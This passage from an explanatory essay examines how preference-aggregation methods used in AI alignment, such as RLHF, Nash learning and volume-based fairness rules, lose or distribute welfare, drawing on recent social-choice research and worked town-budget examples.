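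*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but notes that verifiable world models remain hard to build. The largest practical effort, the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards software. It started in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. By May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and cybersecurity had become the initial focus. The programme still includes research on combining people's preferences about risk into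 specifications, and may later be applied to macroeconomic modelling. Ammann suggests that researchers may need to verify such models for consistency rather than correctness, but a consistent model can still be wrong about what a budget will do.

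## Measuring lost welfare when people only compare options

The guarantees so far depend on citizens being able to give each state of society a numerical rating. Picking the better of two options is much easier, and developers of large language models already collect many such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick one. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A town could use the same procedure for budgets. But a choice between two options gives less information than a pair of ratings, and researchers have calculated how much welfare a society can lose as a result.

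### Choices that follow utilities with some noise

People do not always pick the option they prefer, and they make more mistakes when two options are close. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard description of such choices, gives the probability that a person picks x over y as

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Utilities here run from 0 to 1, and β is again the choice sharpness. When β is 5, a person who prefers x by 0.1 picks it 62 percent of the time, and one who prefers it by 1 picks it 99.3 percent of the time.

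Researchers usually give everyone the same β. This also fixes how one person's utility compares with another's, since two people who make mistakes equally often are then assumed to have equally strong preferences. A resident who answers carelessly is therefore treated as having weak preferences.

If we rescale the town's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and set β at 5, X wins 60 percent of comparisons with Y and 68 percent of those with Z, averaged over the three residents. X also has the highest average utility, so here the comparisons identify the right budget.

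### Identical votes, different welfare

Comparisons can also mislead. Suppose 20 percent of a population prefer x to y by 1, and the other 80 percent prefer y by 0.1. The average utility of x is then higher by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. Yet with β at 5, x wins only 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50.1 percent of comparisons, which is practically a tie. An indifferent population would also produce a tie, and if each person votes once, we cannot tell the two populations apart even with millions of votes. If only 19 percent strongly prefer x, y wins 50.5 percent of comparisons although x still has the higher average utility.

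This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. A preference of 1 is ten times as strong as a preference of 0.1, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that every model of choice has this problem except one in which the probability rises linearly with the difference in utility.

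### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the lost welfare with distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 achieves at least half of the best average utility in every population. They let the number of voters grow without limit so that unlucky samples don't affect the result.

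The welfare shortfall is a difference that describes one policy in one society over its whole future, while distortion is a ratio that describes how a method for turning comparisons into a single decision performs in the least favourable society. A ratio does not depend on the size of the unit of utility, but it needs a meaningful zero. For example, "Always Y" delivers 84 percent of the best average on the town's scale from 1 to 10. Subtracting 1 from every rating lowers this to 81 percent but leaves the shortfall at 10.

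Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At a β of 5 this comes to 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39 percent of the best average utility.

The proof uses a population with one special option and many ordinary ones. A minority has a utility of 1 for the special option and 0 for the rest. The majority has a utility of 0 for the special option and the same small utility for each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair of options ties. The data then look the same whichever option is the special one, so no method can identify it from the data. The table shows three versions of this population for a β of 5.

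| Majority's utility for each ordinary option | Size of the minority | Average utility of the special option | Average utility of an ordinary option | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 2.53 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 2.48 | 0.119 |
| 0.35 | 41.6% | 0.416 | 0.204 | 2.04 | 0.212 |

The ratio is highest when a wrong guess loses very little welfare. It reduces welfare by 1.5 percent of the utility range in the first row and by 21 percent in the last, which is close to the most this construction allows. Judged by the shortfall, the last row is therefore worse, although its distortion is lower.

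The bound rises with β, from 1.08 when β is 1 to 5.0 when β is 10. More reliable voters make the problem worse because only their mistakes show how strong their preferences are. If nobody makes mistakes, the distortion of any voting rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

To gauge realistic values, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick their worst option over their best 1 percent of the time. That implies a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which guarantees at least 43 percent of the attainable welfare. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. It may be for a chatbot's answers, but a government would have a harder time defending so low a guarantee.

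### The Borda count inside RLHF

RLHF does worse than the bound. It fits one score per option to everyone's choices at once, as if a single person had made them all. Halpern and colleagues set out a short proof that the resulting ranking is that of a Borda count, where an option's score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals:

1. Suppose the reward model can give each option any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate against random rivals equals its actual win rate. If an option won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit.
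2. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.
3. The scores therefore rank the options by their actual win rates.

This ranking has a distortion between 3.48 and 6.42 when β is 5, according to the formulas of Gölz and colleagues. The same applies to public leaderboards that rank language models by pooling users' votes in this way, so the top model may serve users worse on average than a lower-ranked one.

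A win rate against random rivals also depends on which rivals are in the pool. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and adding near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to decide when two answers count as similar.

The dependence on rivals does much more harm in practice because developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. Suppose there are three options and β is 5. Of the population, 97.5 percent have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, and the other 2.5 percent want only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which usually wins. But b beats c 3.1 percent of the time, mostly because of the 2.5 percent who want only b, and a beats c 3.0 percent of the time, so b gets a higher score than a. If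 the original model hardly ever produces c, training can only shift it between a and b, and it shifts towards b. The average utility is then 0.025 instead of 0.195, a ratio of almost 8. When β is 10, the same construction can produce a ratio above 600.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this growth is exponential in β. If the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

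These results depend on a mismatch between the options people compare and the options the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs without this mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential growth for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is best read as a warning about badly matched data, since developers can choose which answers people compare.

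### A game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two players instead of giving each option a single score. Each player chooses a policy, which here is a mix of options, and a random person compares one option drawn from each mix. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half of these comparisons on average against every other policy. Such a policy always exists because the game is the same for both players.

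When one option beats all the others, as X does in the town, the policy always picks it. When three options form a cycle, each beating one and losing to another by the same majority margin, the policy picks each option a third of the time.

A policy that holds its own against every rival also does so against the one with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which that is. This is enough to limit the loss. When β is 5, a preference of size g moves the probability of a choice away from one half by at least 0.493g and at most 1.25g. From this, Gölz and colleagues derive that x's win rate over y exceeds one half by at most

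1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y)

Let x be the Nash policy and y the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so this expression cannot be negative. The best average is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times the Nash policy's average, which equals the lower bound. This result holds no matter how the comparisons are sampled or how close the policy must stay to the original model. RLHF has no such guarantee, because it only rewards doing well against the alternatives that are common in the data.

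In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state a related guarantee as a difference, which makes it easier to compare with the shortfall. They take the average utility people would have if each got their favourite option and subtract the highest average that a single policy can deliver. With enough comparisons, the Nash policy loses at most 1.53 times this gap when β is 5.

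In the town, the favourites average 7.33 and X averages 6.33, so the gap is 1 and the loss is at most 1.53 points a year. With the distortion bound alone, the limit would be 3.2 points. Discounted over all future years, the two limits are about 15 and 32 points. Both are far above the actual loss, which is zero because the Nash policy picks X, but comparing them shows how much a modest amount of agreement among residents lowers the limit.

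Brodkey and colleagues mainly study AI services that know something about their users and can give different users different answers. Their method achieves the optimal distortion for every group in a list at the same time, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. A town cannot use this method to choose its budget, because all three residents must share one budget.

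### Asking the same person again

Asking people to compare the same two options several times can reveal differences in strength of preference that don't show up in a single vote. Suppose everyone in the earlier example, where 20 percent strongly prefer x and 80 percent slightly prefer y, compares the options three times. If their answers are independent, 24 percent pick x every time and 19 percent pick y every time. The options still tie overall, but the larger share who always pick x indicates that its supporters feel more strongly.

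A method benefits from having several comparisons per person only if it keeps track of who gave which answers. Gölz and colleagues show that with two or more comparisons per person, their lower bound no longer applies to every method. But it still applies to all methods that rarely pick an option that loses to every other option, including the Borda count and Nash learning.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must repeat a comparison to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ. A straightforward method estimates the strength of each person's preference from their answers, caps the estimate at the largest possible value, and averages over people. The number of repetitions it needs grows like 1/Δ², because the cap makes strong preferences look weaker than they are.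 Aiyer and Shao correct this bias and need only about log(1/Δ) repetitions, which they prove is the best possible rate. One of their methods varies the number of repetitions at random, and the average number does not grow as Δ shrinks.

The growth rate leaves out a constant that depends on β, and the constant can be large. In the example above, after 20 repetitions per person, one of the corrected methods would on average still put x's lead at 0.06 instead of 0.12. Real datasets have far fewer answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite one with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users about language models, or fewer than three votes each. People also remember their earlier answers, so repeated answers are hardly independent.

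*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gets much stronger results from much less data. In the paper's model, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, so a planner could also take inequality into account.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each option has a list of numerical features, each person has a weight for every feature, and a person's utility for an option is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. Everyone's weights have the same overall size, and researchers can make comparisons that isolate any combination of features. Someone who barely cares about x and y must then care about something else, and other comparisons will reveal it. This rules out people who barely care about anything, who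 are the majority in the population that Gölz and colleagues use to prove their lower bound.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

The weak Pareto condition, also called unanimity, is less demanding than high average utility. It requires only that an option everyone prefers to another get the higher score. The Borda count satisfies this condition, and so does RLHF as long as each option can have any score. But a practical reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that unanimity can then fail. Halpern and colleagues explain that the result covers a broad class of fitting methods that calculate the score as a weighted sum of features.

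Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain what goes wrong in the original counterexample. Each option has two features. One type of voter values the sum of the two, and the other values the first feature negatively and ignores the second. The two types therefore rank the options (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. With the right mix of voters, the best-fitting score depends only on the first feature and rises with it. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each option, and the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02). Both types of voter prefer this copy to (0, 0), but its score is lower.

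The same few weights have to account for every comparison. When voters disagree, these weights stay small, because large ones would produce confident but wrong predictions for many votes. Comparisons between very different options then dominate the fit, and a unanimous preference between two similar options hardly affects it. The reversal in this example does little harm because the two options are nearly identical. The theorem proves that reversals can happen, but it doesn't measure how much welfare is lost when they do.

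More flexible reward models do not entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width whose parameters have a suitable limit. But their construction for polynomials needs more options as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

They suggest changing the data instead. For scores that are weighted sums, this restores unanimity under some further assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally and the two options in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Even then, the scores can contradict a majority that ranks all the options consistently.

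Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about these failures when written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, guide a model's training. They treat each principle as a voter. With only two or three such voters, unanimous agreement is common, and a reversal means that the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is worse by every principle. The failures may seem unimportant for a society, because thousands of people rarely all agree.

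### The impact vector

Utilities that depend on features also have an advantage, which is that they make the welfare effects of a model easy to calculate. Wojtowicz and colleagues use them to derive the harm limits mentioned earlier. They consider a model that makes many decisions between two options. For each decision, α is the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and p is the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact vector is

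ψ = average over all decisions of (p − ½) × α

It records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. A person's welfare gain over the coin toss is then the sum of the impacts multiplied by that person's weights:

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

where θₙ is the list of weights of person n.

For example, suppose a food bank decides which of two organisations gets each donation, and people care about need and closeness. Two kinds of decision are equally common. In the first, one organisation scores 2 points higher than the other on need and 1 point lower on closeness. In the second, one organisation scores 1 point higher on need and 2 points lower on closeness. Anna gives need a weight of 3 and closeness a weight of 1, while Ben gives need a weight of 1 and closeness a weight of 3.

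| Rule | Impact on need and closeness | Anna's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the needier organisation | 0.75, −0.75 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Choose the needier one in the first kind of decision and the closer one in the second | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw Anna or Ben at random and follow their preference | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare is a linear function of the impact, although it depends in a complicated way on a model's internal parameters. The attainable impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Finding the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimization problem, for which good methods exist.

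The rule with the highest total, in the second row, gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Anna claims a weight of 30 for need, the rule always chooses the needier organisation and her gain rises from 1 to 1.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if people vote on each decision separately and only the direction of their preference counts. One such rule draws a person at random and follows their preference, so each option's chance of winning is proportional to its votes. But both people in the example would prefer the compromise to this random draw. In the worst case, a random draw achieves only a tiny fraction of the best total welfare.

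RLHF is closely related to this lottery. If the model faces the same mix of decisions in use as in training, and picks options with the fitted probabilities instead of always taking the one with the higher score, it has the same impact as copying the choice of a randomly drawn annotator for each decision. If Anna and Ben never make mistakes, they therefore gain nothing from RLHF, as in the last row. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 1, each gains 0.26. As with distortion, mistakes help because people make them mostly when they care little.

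A limit on harm adds one linear condition per person. Suppose six people have Anna's weights and one has Ben's. Always choosing the needier organisation gives the highest total gain over the coin toss, 7.5, but leaves Ben 1.5 worse off than the coin toss would. If nobody may end up worse off than under the coin toss, the best rule chooses the needier organisation in every decision of the first kind but in only 40 percent of the second kind. The six gain 1.2 each, Ben gains 0, and the total drops to 7.2. In effect, the limit raises Ben's weight in the total from 1 to 1.2.

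Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to real choices people had made about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language model responses and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one group or another. They fitted weights to each participant's choices and calculated everyone's gain under several rules.

The data on language model responses came from 2,387 people. The highest-total rule, RLHF and the random draw each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Harm limits removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

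In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt. In the other two datasets, they also disagreed about which way to decide. The random draw lost only a limited share of the best total welfare in all four datasets, because none had a small group with intense preferences opposed to a nearly indifferent majority. The loss was smaller where the typical majority was larger. When choices were very reliable, the random draw also spread welfare more evenly than the other rules.

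These figures measure welfare by the fitted weights, so they miss any harm that the chosen features leave out. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each language model response to 15 features, and they do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

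## Measures that need no comparison of utility between people

The welfare shortfall and distortion add up different people's utilities, so they depend on a disputed assumption about how one person's utility scale converts to another's. Alamdari and colleagues object that a person's behaviour cannot reveal this conversion, and they propose using only where each person ranks a policy among all the policies the agent could follow.

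### Ranking a policy by volume

An agent can mix actions in any proportion, so there are usually infinitely many policies and nobody can list them in order. Alamdari and colleagues measure rank as a volume instead:

1. For each policy, calculate how often each combination of state and action occurs, giving later years less weight. Scale these frequencies so that they add up to 1.
2. Treat the frequencies as the coordinates of a point. They have to fit the transition probabilities, since a society can only be in a state as often as earlier actions lead there. These conditions are linear, so the possible points form a polytope, which is a polygon in many dimensions.
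3. Multiply each frequency by a person's reward for that combination and add up the results. This gives the policy's value for that person, up to a constant factor. Policies of equal value lie on a flat slice through the polytope.
4. Everything on one side of the slice is worse for that person. The volume of that side, as a share of the whole, is the person's rank for the policy.

Doubling someone's rewards doubles every value but leaves the slice where it is.

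Suppose an agent chooses each year between a road and a bus line for two people, the first of whom wants the road and the second the bus. A policy is then the probability of choosing the road, and the polytope is the line segment from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses the road 70 percent of the time, the first person ranks this policy at 70 percent and the second ranks it at 30 percent. If the road is worth 5 points to the first person and the bus is worth 4 to the second, always choosing the road gives the highest sum of points. If the second person's points are doubled, always choosing the bus does. But in both cases, an even mix makes the lower of the two ranks as high as possible.

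In the town, the polytope is a triangle with "always X", "always Y" and "always Z" at its corners. Both residents put Y between X and Z, but the first ranks "always Y" at 80 percent and the second ranks it at 20 percent. These percentages match those in the lotteries that each resident found exactly as good as Y. Volume ranks therefore reflect how strongly a person feels about one option relative to another, but not how strongly that person feels compared with other people.

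### Two standards of fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone ranks it at q or higher. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy with a q of at least

((ℓ − 1) / ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

where ℓ is the number of combinations of state and action. This is 50 percent for two combinations and 44 percent for three, and it never falls below 1/e, or about 37 percent, however many people there are. The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass. By an inequality that the mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

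The centre of mass is the same whatever people want, so an agent can meet this guarantee without knowing anyone's preferences. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also search for the highest possible q. For each trial value, they calculate how much each person would need and check by linear programming whether any policy provides it. In general the guarantee cannot be improved, because if each of ℓ people dislikes a different one of ℓ options, no policy does better. (In the paper's own example each person *wants* a different option, and with three or more options everyone can then do better than the guarantee.)

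The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, is the set of policies that no group can block. Each group can veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. More precisely, a group that makes up a share s of the population can block a policy if all its members prefer the same set of other policies to it, and that set takes up more than 1 − s of the polytope's volume. If we raise this threshold to 1 − s + ε, for any ε > 0, the core always contains at least one policy. One way to find such a policy is to let each of n people in turn remove slightly less than 1/n of the polytope's volume, starting with the policies they like least.

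*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) turns the core into a graded measure. An option's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, so 0 is best. The table applies both standards to the town.

| Policy | First resident's rank | Second resident's rank | Third resident's rank | Critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |
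| Always Y | 80% | 20% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Always Z | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 28% X, 44% Y, 28% Z | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 40% X, 30% Y, 30% Z | 51% | 64% | 38% | 0 |

The fourth policy has the highest q, but it is outside the core. The first two residents make up two thirds of the town, so a policy is outside the core if they both prefer more than a third of all policies to it, and they both prefer 39 percent to the fourth. Quantile fairness ignores how many people share a preference, so if a hundred newcomers shared the first resident's preferences, the fourth policy would still have the highest q. The core would give the newcomers more power.

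Measured by the average, the last two policies have welfare shortfalls of about 11 and 10, compared with 0 for "always X". Someone who trusts the town's ratings would call this a loss, but someone who thinks the ratings cannot be compared between residents would not accept the figures.

### Voting by volume

Alamdari and colleagues also adapt two voting rules. The Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks. In the town, that policy is "always X", so using ranks does not by itself protect the third resident. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) identifies the Borda count with the standard way of training reward models. Under α-approval, each person approves every policy they rank at α or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

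These rules can be hard to compute. When α is at most 1/e, some policy is approved by everyone and is easy to find once the volumes are known. When α is above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard. At α = 1, where people approve only their very best policies, even getting reasonably close to the highest number of approvals is NP-hard. How hard the Borda winner is to compute is an open question, but a q-quantile fair policy always achieves at least a fraction q of the highest Borda score. Standard optimization software solved all the rules within ten minutes for 10 people, 243 states and 6 actions. Estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours more. Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of people, states and actions would require better algorithms.

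In their experiments, an agent monitors five warehouses and can inspect one at a time. A warehouse left alone can go from normal to risky to having an incident. Each person cares about some of the warehouses, and their penalty for an incident is multiplied by a personal scale between 0.25 and the number of people. The table shows averages over ten randomly generated cases, after rescaling each person's result so that 0 is the worst they could get and 1 is the best. A lower Gini index means more equality.

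| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest q | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

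The rules based on ranks look much fairer, but a good part of this follows from the rescaling, which treats differences between the personal scales as noise. With five people, the largest scale is 20 times the smallest. If one person really suffers 20 times as much from an incident as another, an agent that favours that person may be doing the right thing.

### The list of options matters

Arrow's theorem still applies when preferences cannot be compared between people, so these methods have to give up one of its conditions. They give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a policy's rank depends on every other policy in the polytope.

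Suppose the agent's list includes the road twice, once for each of two equally good contractors. The polytope is now a triangle. If the agent chooses the road with probability p, the person who wants the road ranks the policy at p² and the other person at 1 − p². Their ranks are equal when p is 71 percent, up from 50 percent. With ten contractors, they are equal when p is 93 percent. So whoever draws up the list can change the result without altering anyone's preferences.

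The ranking also depends on how the model describes states. Suppose the model distinguishes a hundred equally likely kinds of weather that affect nothing, and a policy chooses the road 55 percent of the time in each. The person who wants the road would then rank this policy at about 96 percent, compared with 55 percent if the model left out the weather. Almost all policies in this polytope choose the road about half the time overall, so a policy that chooses it slightly more often beats most of them. A high q in a detailed model may therefore reflect only a small advantage.

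Chooi and colleagues make the weighting of options an explicit choice. They study political statements, where the possible texts are endless, and weight a set of statements by how often a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce them. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and insults a minority 1 percent of the time. Even a small minority can then block the insult, because its members prefer nearly everything else the model produces. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source itself has to be acceptable to everyone. They suggest, among other options, drawing a random member of the population and generating a statement from that person's point of view.

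They also give a simple way to find a good statement. Many statements are drawn, then randomly chosen people, one at a time, each strike out the statement they like least until one is left. The number of statements needed grows roughly like 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. But for an ε of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements, and the first person would have to find the one they like least among them. Pairwise comparisons are easier to answer, but this person would need to make nearly 10,800 of them.

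In simulations, much smaller samples were enough. A language model simulated 100 voters on each of six topics, and each voting rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a rule based on vetoes had an average critical ε of 0.0008, compared with 0.011 for the Schulze rule, which an existing AI mediation system uses. Picking a statement at random gave 0.061, and picking the one with the most first choices gave 0.087. Statements that a language model wrote as compromises did fairly well with a mixed population. When all the voters were conservative, the critical ε of these statements on abortion rose to between 0.11 and 0.28, depending on what information the model was given about the voters, while the veto rule stayed at 0.001.

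### A fair share of the decisions

Proportionality is another yardstick that avoids adding up utilities. If 51 percent of voters always agree and the majority decides every time, they get their way in 100 percent of decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, instead require a group's share of the decisions to match its share of the voters. Each person says which options they approve in each round, and the standard comes in two main strengths. Take a group that agrees on some option in k rounds and makes up at least ℓ/k of the voters:

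- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least ℓ decisions that some member approves. It can be a different member each time.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member to approve ℓ of the decisions.

If each resident of the town approves only their favourite, X must win six times in nine years and Z three times. The third resident then gets a turn, which the yearly welfare calculation gave the agent no reason to provide. The shortfall under the average is about 7.8 if the turns are spread evenly and continue indefinitely. If the first and third residents also approve Y, one of the rules below chooses only X and Y, about equally often, and the shortfall drops to about 5. The result therefore depends on how readily people approve options.

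Chandak and colleagues examine three rules:

- Sequential Phragmén places a load of 1 on the supporters of each decision and picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible. People who have rarely got their way carry little load, so their choices become easier to adopt. It satisfies PJR and needs only the current votes.
- The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone the same budget to spend on decisions they approve. It satisfies EJR for groups that agree in every round, but has to know the number of rounds in advance.
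- Proportional Approval Voting counts a person's first approved decision as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and maximizes the total. It satisfies EJR in full but has to know all the votes in advance.

No rule can satisfy EJR in full without knowing future votes, so an agent that governs year by year can only guarantee something weaker. The model also assumes that each decision leaves later options unchanged, which is rarely true of budgets.

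Approved outcomes can be spread more evenly with little loss in average approval. Chandak and colleagues tested Proportional Approval Voting on ballots from American elections in 15 counties and found that it spread approved outcomes much more evenly than the actual method, with almost the same average. In another test, they trained models of moral preferences for 197 countries on dilemmas about self-driving cars, then had the models vote on dilemmas chosen because countries disagreed about them. A single model trained on equal amounts of data from every country matched the most popular choice in 84 percent of rounds, and the proportional rules gave much more equal results.

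An agent may have to use one fixed rule instead of keeping track of whose turn it is. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that score items by weighted features and rank them by score, as a food bank might rank recipients. They want a group that makes up a share α of the population to agree with the resulting order on at least a share α of pairs of items, averaged over many rankings. Averaging everyone's weights can fail this test completely. If 60 percent of people have exactly the opposite weights from the other 40 percent, the average produces the majority's ranking, and the minority disagrees with it on every pair.

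Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean, the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to people's own weights, with larger groups counting more. In this example it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60 percent of its comparisons and the minority with 40 percent. The researchers prove that every group gets its share in this sense if the items' features vary equally in all directions. On three real datasets, people were so similar that every method met this standard. When the researchers selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean did substantially better than the average.

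This standard is weak. A random order would agree with everyone on half of the pairs, but an order could agree with a group of 10 percent on far fewer pairs and still give that group its fair share. In the example, the angular mean also relies mostly on features that neither group cares about.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies proportionality to language models. Its method infers from pairwise comparisons which mixes of groups could have produced the data, then trains a policy that serves the groups in proportion to their size. A setting adjusts the balance between proportionality and choosing the option that beats each of the others by majority vote.

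### A fair share of the statements

A summary of public opinion can include a separate statement for each group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a short list of k statements that represents n people. They assign each person to one of the statements, with nearly the same number of people per statement. The list is fair if there is no group of at least n/k people who all rate some missing statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below that level.

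"Generative Social Choice" presents a procedure for choosing k statements to represent the views of n people. The procedure finds the statement and the group of n/k people for which the lowest rating that anyone in the group gives the statement is highest. It adds the statement to the list, removes the group and repeats. The paper proves that the resulting list is fair if the language model predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. In a trial on abortion policy, the procedure produced five statements from the views of 100 Americans. Of 100 other Americans who were shown the statements, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

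This test does compare levels of utility between people, because one person's "excellently" has to mean the same level as another's, but it doesn't compare differences in utility. Fish and colleagues considered a version without the common level, in which a group can object whenever all its members would prefer another statement. Sometimes no list of statements can satisfy that version.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for a model that makes mistakes and limits the total number of words in the list of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the nine should get 90 percent of the words. The guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are off by at most 1 point, and its statements win at least 80 percent of the supporters that the best possible statement would. The proof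 then rules out complaints from any group that is at least 25 percent larger than the minimum size and whose members all miss out by more than 2 points.

In tests on drug reviews and a city's online consultation, between 5 and 19 percent of the sampled alternative statements gave some group a valid complaint against the system's lists, compared with 13 to 68 percent for four simpler methods. A language model supplied the ratings, so the people who wrote the reviews and comments never judged the lists.

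*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) is closer to the case of an agent that acts step by step. It models writing a statement as a Markov decision process in which each action adds a piece of text, and the policy can be random. The policy is fair if no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off and no member worse off. Each person compares only their own expected utilities, so the scale of each person's utility doesn't matter.

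### Mild majorities and severe losses

Measures that avoid comparing utility between people do not distinguish a small loss from a severe one. Suppose two of three people prefer a road to a bus line by 0.1 points a year, and the third loses 8 points a year without the bus. The agent should always choose the bus if the goal is to maximize the average.

| Method | How often it chooses the road | Welfare shortfall by the average |
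|---|---|---|
| Borda count by volume | Always | 26 |
| Proportional veto core | Two thirds of the time | 17 |
| Proportional share of decisions | Two thirds of the time | 17 |
| Highest q | Half the time | 13 |

Every method would select the road just as often if the third person lost only 0.01 points. Proportionality and the veto core limit how often the majority can impose the loss, but the third person may lose their job after even one year without a bus.

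Chandak and colleagues note that some issues may matter more to certain minorities, and suggest letting people rank options or state a utility for each, instead of only approving options. Repeated decisions could also let people show indirectly how much they care about each issue. Under Sequential Phragmén, someone who approves nothing on minor issues takes on no load from them and so has more influence later. But this rewards people for hiding what they want, and no proportional rule can remove every incentive to misreport.

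Chooi and colleagues show how weighting the options can bring back the intensity of people's preferences. If an option's weight is its share of everyone's total utility, a group needs more members to block an option that people value highly. To calculate these weights, they scale each person's utilities to add up to the same total, which itself compares utility between people.

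## Experiments that score AI models as allocators

A language model can divide work or money among people without calculating a welfare function. To find out how well its choices serve a group, researchers give it something to allocate in a simulation and score the result. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 models in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*.

### A mayor with twelve workers

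The prompt tells the model that it is the mayor of a small town with a large project to complete. Its 12 workers are smaller language models. The tasks are mathematics problems and factual questions that require combining several pieces of evidence. A run goes as follows:

1. The mayor sees each worker's results on standard tests.
2. It assigns the first task to one worker, who earns a commission whether or not the answer is right.
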